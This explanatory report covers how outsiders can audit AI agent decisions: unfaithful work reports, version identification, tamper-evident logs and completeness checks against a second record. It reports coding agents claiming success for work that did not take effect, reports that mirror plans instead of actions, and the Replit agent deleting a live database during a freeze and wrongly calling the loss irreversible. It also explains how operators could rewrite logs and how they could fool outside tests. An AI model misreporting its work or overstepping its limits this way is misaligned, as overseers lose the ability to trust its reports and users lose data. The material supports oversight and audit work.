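Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found many more errors through closer reading. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they checked the claims in 435 reports against the commands the agents had run and the results they got back, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. This is compatible with the 1.7% for pull requests, since a report can contain many claims and one bad claim was enough for the report to be counted.

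The agents had often done real work that didn't reach its target. One reported "Done" after 225 tests passed and it uploaded its changes, but it had sent them to a branch the pull request didn't use. Another reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although maintainers had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. A third reported its fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that listed an older version. Each agent either had no confirmation that its change took effect or relied on confirmation of something else.

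Agents' reports can also reflect what the agent planned rather than what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans, tool calls and final reports across 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, though any summary has to leave things out. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Readers would therefore be most likely to mistake a proposal for a result in the sessions where the two differed most.

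An independent check on the target system may help show which changes took effect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where an agent might announce a refund that isn't in the database. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of the cases they had failed, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. Telecom is only one domain and may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the check caused the lower rate.

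Asking another language model to read the transcript didn't work well, because Advani's AI judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. The best judge scored 0.65 on those tasks, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

Handing work to another system also creates a risk of false completion claims. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), such claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A housing agent that passes its cuts to a payment system would face a similar risk if it lost access to that system.

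### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using while trying out the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the deletion happened during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. Lemkin's instructions, as SFist (2025) reports them, included "always show all proposed changes before implementing", but the agent deleted the database without first showing him a proposal he could refuse.

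The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion with Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier state. Lemkin repeated this on social media, but LatestLY reproduces a later post in which he corrected himself and said the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback would also undo database changes. The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed, but wrong that it couldn't be reversed.

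At least one public record still contains the mistake. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss", so someone relying on it would be wrong about the final state of the database.

Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. He also accused the agent of fabricating data. Masad's statement, as quoted in Fortune, doesn't address that accusation. Masad announced a planning-only mode and the automatic separation of development databases from live ones. With that separation, deletions an agent makes in the development copy don't affect the live data, even if the agent ignores an instruction to ask first.

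## How can an outsider tell which version of the system made a decision?

Entry 4417 in the housing agency's log identifies the acting system as the housing agent, "with its version". Suppose that is version 3.2. The agency has admitted that the agent counted 700 euros of overtime when the household had earned only 200, and the auditor wants to know why. Perhaps the agent read the payslip's year-to-date column instead of the monthly one. If a new prompt caused the mistake, every assessment made with that prompt may contain the same error, and the agency will have to recheck them all.

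The label "3.2" is useful only if someone recorded what version 3.2 consisted of. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts of a hosted AI system that can affect its behaviour: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), system prompts, document retrieval, misuse filters, generation settings, hardware and serving software. The housing agency would add its tools and income rules. Changing any one of these can change a decision, even if everything else stays the same.

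Even a routine model upgrade can affect decisions, so a student's grade could depend on when a model read the essay. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five version changes in models used to grade essays. In four, a standard measure of agreement between raters changed by more than chance would explain. It rose slightly between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by about 0.09 to 0.13 between 4.5 and 4.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

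Once the auditor knows the version, the agency can run that version again on the same payslip. One run proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. But if version 3.2 picks the wrong column in 90 of 100 runs and version 3.1 picks it in only two, the error was likely caused by whatever changed between them.

### Joining the two logs

An outsider can match the cut in the decision log with a prompt in the system change log by date only if one version was running at the time. Operators often run two versions side by side while they try out an update.

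| Version | In use | Prompt | Income rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 to 4 March | 14 | 7 |
| 3.2 | From 2 March for one household in ten, from 4 March for all | 15 | 7 |

The cut on 3 March could have come from either version. Only a version identifier, written into entry 4417 when the agent acted, shows that it was version 3.2. The identifier must also refer to a single configuration. If the agency edits prompt 15 and keeps the label "3.2", the auditor will rerun the wrong system without knowing it.

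Zhao and colleagues apply this to the common claim that the deployed agent is the one its operator documented. The auditor compares the identifiers in the record of a run with those in force at the time. They must match for the model, its tool descriptions, and each control around it, such as the approval step. An auditor who checked only the model would miss an approval step that someone had switched off.

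*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) also distinguishes the model and its configuration from the workload, which is the particular running copy. One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. If one of the agency's servers missed the update, its decisions after 4 March would still come from version 3.1, even if the change log recorded the update. Each copy should therefore report the version it has loaded.

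### A trail from training to deployment

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that logs changes to a language model system throughout the model's life. Software adds an entry when fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) starts or ends, when an evaluation finishes, when a deployment goes live, and when somebody changes the prompt template or widens the rollout. Shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment link these entries. In the bank scenario, reviewers could retrieve all the entries for the mortgage chatbot's deployment and find the prompt template in use when the customer complained.

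People add three further kinds of entry. An approval authorises a step such as deployment. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, and the models or deployments it covers. An industry could then require an approval before every deployment, and a simple program could flag any deployment without one.

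Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this is feasible. It connects to common training and web-serving software, and managers enter their approvals and reasons through a command-line tool. Once the system is live, the library records fingerprints of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. These records would help the housing agency prove that a saved copy of a response is genuine, but they wouldn't show a cut from 620 to 480 euros, so the agency would still need a decision log.

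The design has a weakness in how it links the two logs. The core fields include a deployment identifier, but the prompt identifier goes into a free-form "details" field. If an operator changes the prompt within an existing deployment, the deployment identifier stays the same and the auditor must again match the logs by time. An operator can avoid this by issuing a new identifier for every configuration change.

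The researchers acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, and that a busy system could produce millions of records. Their two case studies are imagined scenarios, and they leave to future work how auditors and developers would use such a trail in practice.

### When the name stays and the model changes

Most organisations the size of a housing agency don't run their own large model. They send requests to a provider's servers through an API, and the provider can change the model behind it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the usual remedy, version control, requires authority over the model that these customers don't have.

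Providers typically offer two kinds of model name. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a snapshot name is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of `deepseek-chat`, an alias available since May 2024 whose underlying model has changed several times. An agency that logged only this name would have recorded almost nothing about which version it used.

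Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, and five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model it served was the one described in its safety evaluations. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The study used only public documents and ordinary API access, so an appointed auditor might be able to find out more.

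Snapshot names may not identify the version either. Some OpenAI responses carry a code, `system_fingerprint`, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months and found that no name, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify one configuration. A new code might reflect only a hardware change. The code is still worth logging, because two decisions with different codes may not have come from the same system.

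In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

### Published prompts and code

Some companies publish part of their configuration, which can help outsiders notice changes. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a system prompt that users could read, so in February 2025 they noticed a new instruction in it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who hadn't asked for confirmation, and that the company reversed the change.

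In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May "at approximately 3:15 AM PST". Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that this person had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change.

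The stated time is slightly ambiguous because California keeps daylight time in May, so 3:15 Pacific Standard Time, read literally, was 4:15 on local clocks. Anyone sorting Grok's answers into those given before and after the prompt change couldn't be sure where that hour's answers belong. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible. Recording the prompt version with each answer would have settled that.

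GitHub gives every saved change an identifier computed from its content, so a journalist can cite the exact prompt text that xAI published. But the published prompt may not be the one Grok runs. Unless Grok loads its prompt directly from the public copy, which outsiders can't see, a person who can edit the live prompt without review may be able to do so without updating that copy. Publication also didn't stop bad prompts from reaching users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents with modified Grok prompts in 2025, two blamed on employees and one on a bad update.

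Anthropic also publishes system prompts, which made it and xAI unusual among the large companies checked in Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. A dated prompt lets a reader match a conversation to the text supposedly in use that day, though the same doubt remains about whether that text was running. The published prompt may also be irrelevant to the housing agency, which would write its own when using a model through an API.

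Asking the chatbot about its configuration doesn't resolve the doubt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from other developers a system prompt that identified them as Meta's LLaMA. The models then became much less reliable at naming their real family or developer. A model's description of itself can therefore depend on the prompt the outsider is trying to check.

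Outsiders can't confirm that the recommendation code X has published is the code that ranks its posts. For software that people download, developers can use reproducible builds, in which the same source code always yields an identical program, so a user can build the program and compare it with the one they received. Nobody outside X receives its ranking program, so outsiders can't make this comparison. The ranking also depends on trained weights and user data, which aren't part of the source code.

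### Fingerprints and hardware checks

An operator can offer stronger evidence by recording a signed fingerprint, or hash, of its configuration. The housing agency could compute one from its prompt, tool descriptions, settings and rules, and include it in every log entry. It could publish the fingerprint even if the prompt were confidential. An auditor who later received the files could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the files were the same ones the agency had fingerprinted.

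The agency has to keep the old files, because nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. The check shows that the files match the log, but it can't show that the agent was running them, since the agency's own software wrote both. For a hosted model, the agency has no weights to fingerprint, so it can record only the name and codes that the provider supplies.

Hardware attestation can show what software was running. A protected area of a processor measures the software loaded into it and signs the result, so a customer can check that the software matches the expected version. The customer then relies mainly on the chip's design instead of the provider's word. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising route, but providers have to adopt it. A valid attestation of the program may also reveal nothing about the prompt if the system fetches it from a database after starting up.

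Cryptographic proofs could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, but they have been too slow for everyday use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes the same approach and aims to keep the overhead low for honest providers.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

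Without the provider's help, outsiders can still send the same questions repeatedly and watch for a change in the answers. One inexpensive method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These figures fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages from two periods:

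$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens observed, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second periods. A large $S$ suggests that something changed.

For more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider. They compared adjacent blocks of 24 readings and flagged a change only if the resulting score, $S$, was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but none has been confirmed. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

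They found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, which seems to conflict with the unstable OpenAI codes that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded. The studies differ in method and probably in period, but both results could be right if many of the configuration changes barely affected the output. The strict threshold would also have filtered out small shifts.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. They therefore developed a test that needs only the output text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts where two first tokens are practically tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at its least random setting. A slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

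If two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all match a quarter of the time, so one day's result on one prompt is weak evidence of whether the model has changed. The researchers used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only when the difference lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight changes at 53 endpoints. One matches an entry in Together AI's public change log, which lists a redirection on 29 January of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The other seven have no direct confirmation. The four-day rule reduces false alarms, but it would miss a change as brief as the period when GPT-4o became too agreeable.

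A determined provider could defeat many of these tests. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise likely test questions and send them to the advertised model, while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined had terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage outside evaluation.

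The bigger obstacle for the cut of 3 March is that a test can't reveal a change in the model between February and March unless somebody collected answers in February. A newspaper also can't send test prompts to an agent inside a public agency. The agency could test its provider's model itself and keep the results with its system change log. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks at about 52 cents per endpoint per year for the inexpensive models they monitored.

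## How can an outsider tell whether entries were altered later?

The housing agency controls the file that contains entry 4417, including the version number. Suppose the agent made the cut of 3 March without an approval, so the entry originally cited none. In June, after the household complains, somebody at the agency adds "approval 5512" to the entry. An auditor who arrives in July finds a cut that a caseworker apparently approved. The auditor can't rely on the file's date to reveal the edit, because a person who can edit a file can usually reset its date too.

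Cryptography can make it possible to detect that this person edited or deleted the entry, but it can't prevent the change. Detection works only if someone outside the agency has kept a small piece of evidence from before June.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A cryptographic hash function produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, that can identify a file or a configuration. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a text of any length into a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

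Two hashes match only if the text behind them is exactly the same. One program might write the household's support as "480" and another as "480.0", which would produce different hashes. Log designs therefore prescribe one exact way to write each entry before hashing it.

Hashing each entry separately would achieve little, because the person who changes an entry could replace its hash too. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before:

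$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $c_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry, $\|$ joins the two end to end, and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 4417, its text no longer matches its stored hash. If they recompute that hash, entry 4418 no longer matches, because its hash depended on the old value. They would have to recompute every later hash to remove the mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also includes a sequence number in each hash, so its checking program can distinguish a gap in the numbering from an edited entry.

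A signer uses a secret private key to produce a digital signature for a particular text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who edits a signed entry without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new text. But if the agency holds the key, it can edit an entry and sign it again.

### Eight entries in a tree

To check one entry against the end of a long chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry and, in the simple chain above, read other households' details. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs.

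Entries 4415 to 4422 are numbered 1 to 8 here, so the household's cut is entry 3. The agency hashes each entry to get `h1` to `h8`. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so `h3-4` is the hash of `h3` followed by `h4`. It repeats this until one hash, the root, is left.

```
                    root
          h1-4                h5-8
     h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
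    h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Adding an approval number to entry 3 changes `h3`, which in turn changes `h3-4`, `h1-4` and the root. The other eleven hashes stay the same. An auditor who noted the root in March needs only that value to detect in July that something in the eight entries has changed.

The tree also allows an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor has the March root and a copy of entry 3. The agency supplies three hashes, `h4`, `h1-2` and `h5-8`, and the auditor does the rest:

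1. Hash entry 3 to get `h3`.
2. Combine `h3` with `h4` to get `h3-4`.
3. Combine `h1-2` with `h3-4` to get `h1-4`.
4. Combine `h1-4` with `h5-8` to get the root.

If the result matches the March root, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the agency computed that root. If the copy contains an approval number that somebody added in June, the result won't match.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, and twenty are enough for a million, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares an 800-megabyte proof from a classic hash chain with a three-kilobyte proof from the paper's tree structure.

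An outsider also needs a growth proof (Crosby and Wallach call it an incremental proof), which shows that the agency has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of `h1-4` followed by `h5-6`. The log now has eight entries, and the agency supplies `h1-4`, `h5-6` and `h7-8`. The auditor combines the first two to reproduce the old root, then uses all three to reproduce the new one. If somebody had changed entry 3 in the meantime, `h1-4` would differ between the two trees, and no single set of hashes could produce both roots.

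An outsider needs the growth proof because it ties the July log to the March one. An inclusion proof alone wouldn't be enough, since the agency could produce a valid one for the altered entry, which is in the July log.

These proofs reveal hashes instead of other people's entries, but a hash doesn't hide contents that are easy to guess. A person who receives `h4` and knows most of what entry 4 contains could try each plausible amount of support until one produces `h4`. Including a long random number in every entry prevents this.

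### Why an operator can rewrite its own log

The auditor in these examples had an old root. If the auditor didn't have one, the agency could change entry 3, recompute the four affected hashes and present a consistent tree. A hash chain takes more work to rebuild, but not enough to deter tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording an event in a hash chain took about 48 microseconds. At that rate, an operator could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

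Researchers tested which protection catches which change by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events at ten positions, including the last two, and running a checking program each time. The most serious attack is a fork, in which two versions of the log have the same early entries but different later ones.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With a checkpoint outside |
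|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0 of 10 found | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forked log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final entry, since no later entry depended on it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that its log caught altered entries and forged signatures but similarly missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, the trees caught changes to the final entry, but only because the tamperer left the tree's stored hashes alone. An operator rewriting its own log would replace those hashes too, creating a fork that only the method in the last column can detect.

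The last column depends on a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the log, taken at a given moment, that the operator can't change. A checkpoint needs only the number of entries and either the root or, for a chain, the latest hash. If the auditor received one on the evening of 3 March, the agency can't hide the approval added in June. To do so, it would have to produce a log with the same number of entries and the same root but a different entry 3, which would require finding two texts with the same hash.

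A signature is useful even though the agency holds the key, because it makes it hard for the agency to claim later that the auditor made up the March root. If two signed checkpoints have the same number of entries but different roots, someone has tampered with the log or stolen the key. The agency could print a signed checkpoint on each decision letter, so that hundreds of households would hold evidence without having to understand it.

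The scale that Nian and colleagues use for evidence integrity rates signed logs too highly. It runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, which they say a third party can verify without relying on the original system. But a third party can verify only that the holder of the key signed the log. The operator would normally hold the key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again. The scale would need a further level for logs with outside checkpoints.

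Checkpoints also have to exist before the dispute. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls for a timestamp issued by a trusted authority before any challenge to the decision. If the housing agency starts signing its log in July, the signatures can expose later changes but, as Nian and colleagues point out, can't show that nobody altered the log before then.

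### From secure logs to public certificates

Linking records by their hashes comes from Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping, according to *NovaFabric* (2026). Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, applied it to a machine that an attacker might take over, aiming to protect the entries written before the takeover.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a scheme in which a logging machine starts by sharing a secret key with a trusted machine. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate an entry, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Because the hash can't be reversed, the attacker can't recover the earlier keys and forge entries 1 to 100. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can recompute all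 the others and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after the takeover, the attacker controls what the machine logs. The attacker can also delete earlier entries, and the trusted machine can detect this only when the two machines next communicate. A bigger problem for the household is that the scheme relies on the logging machine to erase its old keys. A dishonest agency could keep copies of the keys from the first day and use them to rewrite any entry.

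Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the logger starts out honest. In their design, whoever sends an event to the log gets back a signed checkpoint and immediately passes it to auditors, who then demand inclusion and growth proofs. At least one auditor must be honest, and audits must be frequent, because a logger that knows a checkpoint will go unchecked can tamper with the entries that only that checkpoint covers. The design therefore needs people who keep asking for proofs, and arranging this is harder than providing the software.

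Certificate Transparency applied the same approach to the web. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine site. If a company that issues certificates makes a mistake or gets hacked, an impostor could obtain a certificate for a bank's address. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any that it didn't request. In *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Nordberg (2014) notes that these logs use Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach described them.

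The operator of a public log can still deceive people by showing them different versions. The housing agency could give the auditor a checkpoint for a version in which entry 3 has no approval, and give the newspaper a checkpoint for a version in which entry 3 has one. Each version would pass every inclusion and growth proof, so the auditor and the newspaper would discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints. *NovaFabric* recounts that Certificate Transparency called for such comparisons but left the method for later. *NovaFabric* instead has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

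For a decision log, witnesses matter more than the hash tree. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log for AI policy decisions that has signed roots but no public service, checkpoint comparison or witnesses. The paper therefore calls the log a local evidence mechanism and does not claim that it is a transparency system.

A housing log can't copy Certificate Transparency completely, because certificates are public and household incomes are private. In Certificate Transparency, a bank can search the whole log for certificates issued in its name. A household could use an inclusion proof to check that its own entry is in the housing log, but it would need an auditor to examine the other entries.

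### Designs for AI agents and their costs

Aegis, which signs and chains its records, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, and the slowest 1% of calls took at least 23.1 milliseconds. These times suggest that speed is no obstacle, but they are better evidence of how long it takes to check calls in advance than of how long it takes to protect the log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) lists the timed steps as extracting the call's text, a round trip to the gateway that checks it, classifying the call and applying the policies. The list doesn't include signing or hashing.

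In *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026), plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds per event, while the full system with a protected log took 47.6, about 27 microseconds more. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, mostly because the entries have more structure. The tests used mainly synthetic events, though the pattern was similar on 38 events from real coding-agent runs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, measured on a laptop without heavy load.

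The cost depends much more on who holds the checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* writes them to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that recording one checkpoint per 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These projections combine measured usage with assumed fees, so the real price could be quite different.

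More frequent checkpoints take more resources but leave less time for tampering. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events gives the operator up to 100 seconds to change an entry before a checkpoint covers it. A checkpoint every 1,000 events gives the operator up to about 17 minutes. An operator could also delay a checkpoint on purpose, so someone has to watch for late ones.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on anyone they trust. A timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if they have already agreed on an auditor. *Mandato* (2026), for example, puts a standard timestamp on the root of each batch of records. The housing agency already has an appointed auditor and makes only a few hundred cuts a month, so a daily email to the auditor would probably be enough.

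Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026) describes an even simpler design, a small open-source Python package by Brian Kuan. It writes each of an agent's actions as one line in a hash-chained file, and anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. An operator could still delete a day's records and rebuild the chain, so a witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor runs the witness, its customers gain no proof that the records are intact. This point is correct, though Kuan has an interest in stressing it because he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

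Operators may also have to erase personal data, even though the log is meant to be unalterable. *aiAuthZ* makes this possible by chaining fingerprints of the sensitive content and storing the content separately in encrypted form. The operator can later erase the encrypted content and add an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its checks, and the outcome of each decision remains on record. As with redaction, however, an auditor can no longer use the erased details to recalculate a decision.

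### What the proofs leave out

*Mandato* claims that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify its "completeness and integrity". The auditor can verify completeness only in the narrow sense that nobody has removed an entry since the checkpoint that covers it. If an agent acts outside the logging software, there is no entry to hash, and every proof still passes, as with the signed log that lacked the fourth email. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals for this reason.

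The proofs also don't show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded. When the agent misread 200 euros of overtime as 700, a hash chain would have preserved the 700, and the agency could have proved years later that nobody had altered it. An auditor would have to check the payslip to find the mistake.

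## How can an outsider tell whether a log is complete and true?

If a cut was never logged, the auditor has no entry to compare with a payslip. Suppose the housing agency claims that a caseworker approved every cut the agent made in March. The log for that month lists 300 cuts, each with an approval number, and every hash and signature is valid. All 300 fit the claim, but the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent made other cuts that were never recorded.

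### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories, as they did for the logged click in the email case. In one history of March, the agent made 300 cuts and a caseworker approved them all. In the other, the agent also made a 301st cut without approval, which the agency's software left out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first.

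Let $R(w)$ be the records that exist in history $w$, and let $V$ be the auditor's rule for turning records into a verdict. The rule depends only on the records, so

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2))$$

"Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

A proven exception contradicts the agency's claim even if many other records are missing. Suppose the agency claims that every cut was approved, but the payment system shows that the agent cut household 20958's support, and the complete approval register holds no approval for that cut. The auditor can return "contradicted" because the missing records couldn't include an approval for this cut.

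Supporting the claim that every cut was approved is harder, because the agency could make an unapproved cut and leave it out of the log. If that cut wouldn't change any of the auditor's records, the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true. Besides the signed log, the auditor needs a record that the extra cut would change and that the agency's AI team can't edit. For example, if every cut has to pass through a payment system that keeps its own log, a cut missing from the agency's log would still appear in the payment log, where the auditor could detect it.

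The proof concerns certainty, and Zhao and colleagues don't address sampling. An auditor without a complete second record could check the bank statements of 300 households chosen at random. If none showed an unlogged cut, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of households had one. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that every cut was logged.

### Matching the log with the payment system

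The payment system acts here as a second writer, a party or component that the audited system doesn't control and that keeps its own record of the same events. Suppose another department runs the payment system, whose log shows which program made each change. The auditor matches the two logs by transaction number and compares the amounts. Four of the results might look like this.

| Household | Decision log | Payment system | Result |
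|---|---|---|---|
| 20931 | 620 to 480 euros | 620 to 480 euros | Match |
| 20944 | 510 to 450 euros | No change | Logged cut didn't take effect |
| 20958 | No entry | 700 to 560 euros | Cut missing from the log |
| 20967 | 540 to 500 euros | 540 to 400 euros | Wrong amount in the log |

If the auditor starts from the decision log and looks up each entry in the payment system, they will find the problems with households 20944 and 20967. They won't find the cut for household 20958, because it isn't in the log. To find it, the auditor has to start from the payment system and look for each change in the log. Matching in both directions tests what financial auditors call occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (all the events are on record).

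The auditor should look for an explanation for a mismatch before calling it misconduct. The payment system may have rejected the cut for household 20944, or may still be holding it until the end of the month. A cut the agent made on 31 March could reach the payment system on 1 April, so the auditor should request a few extra days of records on either side of the audit period.

A match between the decision log and the payment system doesn't prove that the whole log entry is true. An auditor can use the payment system to confirm that household 20931's support fell to 480 euros, but needs the approval register to check whether a caseworker approved the cut. Comparing the two records also can't reveal a misread payslip, because both would contain the same wrong amount.

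### When the second record fails

The proofs by Zhao and colleagues rest on a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents any, the second writer is outside that party's control and accurately records whatever passes through, and an approval under a signed-in account always comes from the account's holder.

Each assumption could fail at the housing agency. If the payment system loses an hour of its log, the log could be missing a cut made in that hour, and the auditor again can't tell whether the claim about March is true. If the system attributes a caseworker's manual change to the agent, or if the approval register is incomplete, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

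The agent might also bypass the payment system. For example, it could leave a household's support at 620 euros but recover 140 euros a month through a separate debt-collection program. Both logs would agree even though the household lost money. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider a second record necessary but not sufficient, because the auditor also needs evidence that no relevant action can bypass it.

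*HANSARD* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, puts recording components at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each component numbers its entries, so an omission on a channel it monitors leaves a gap in the numbering. The design still has to assume that every important action goes through a monitored channel.

Two records can also omit the same event. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) describes a small test on 48 runs of synthetic accounting tasks. Researchers deleted tool calls from copies of the agent's record, then compared the copies with a second record made as each tool finished. They found every deletion, with no false alarms. But the comparison couldn't reveal a call missing from both records, and the researchers didn't test an observer independent of the system.

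### A test with coding agents

Dai and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on whether people and models can rely on the records that agents' harnesses write. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None produced a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a partial version, an append-only audit log, but an outsider would still have to trust the software. Fourteen of the sixteen kept no durable record of a session, or they rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

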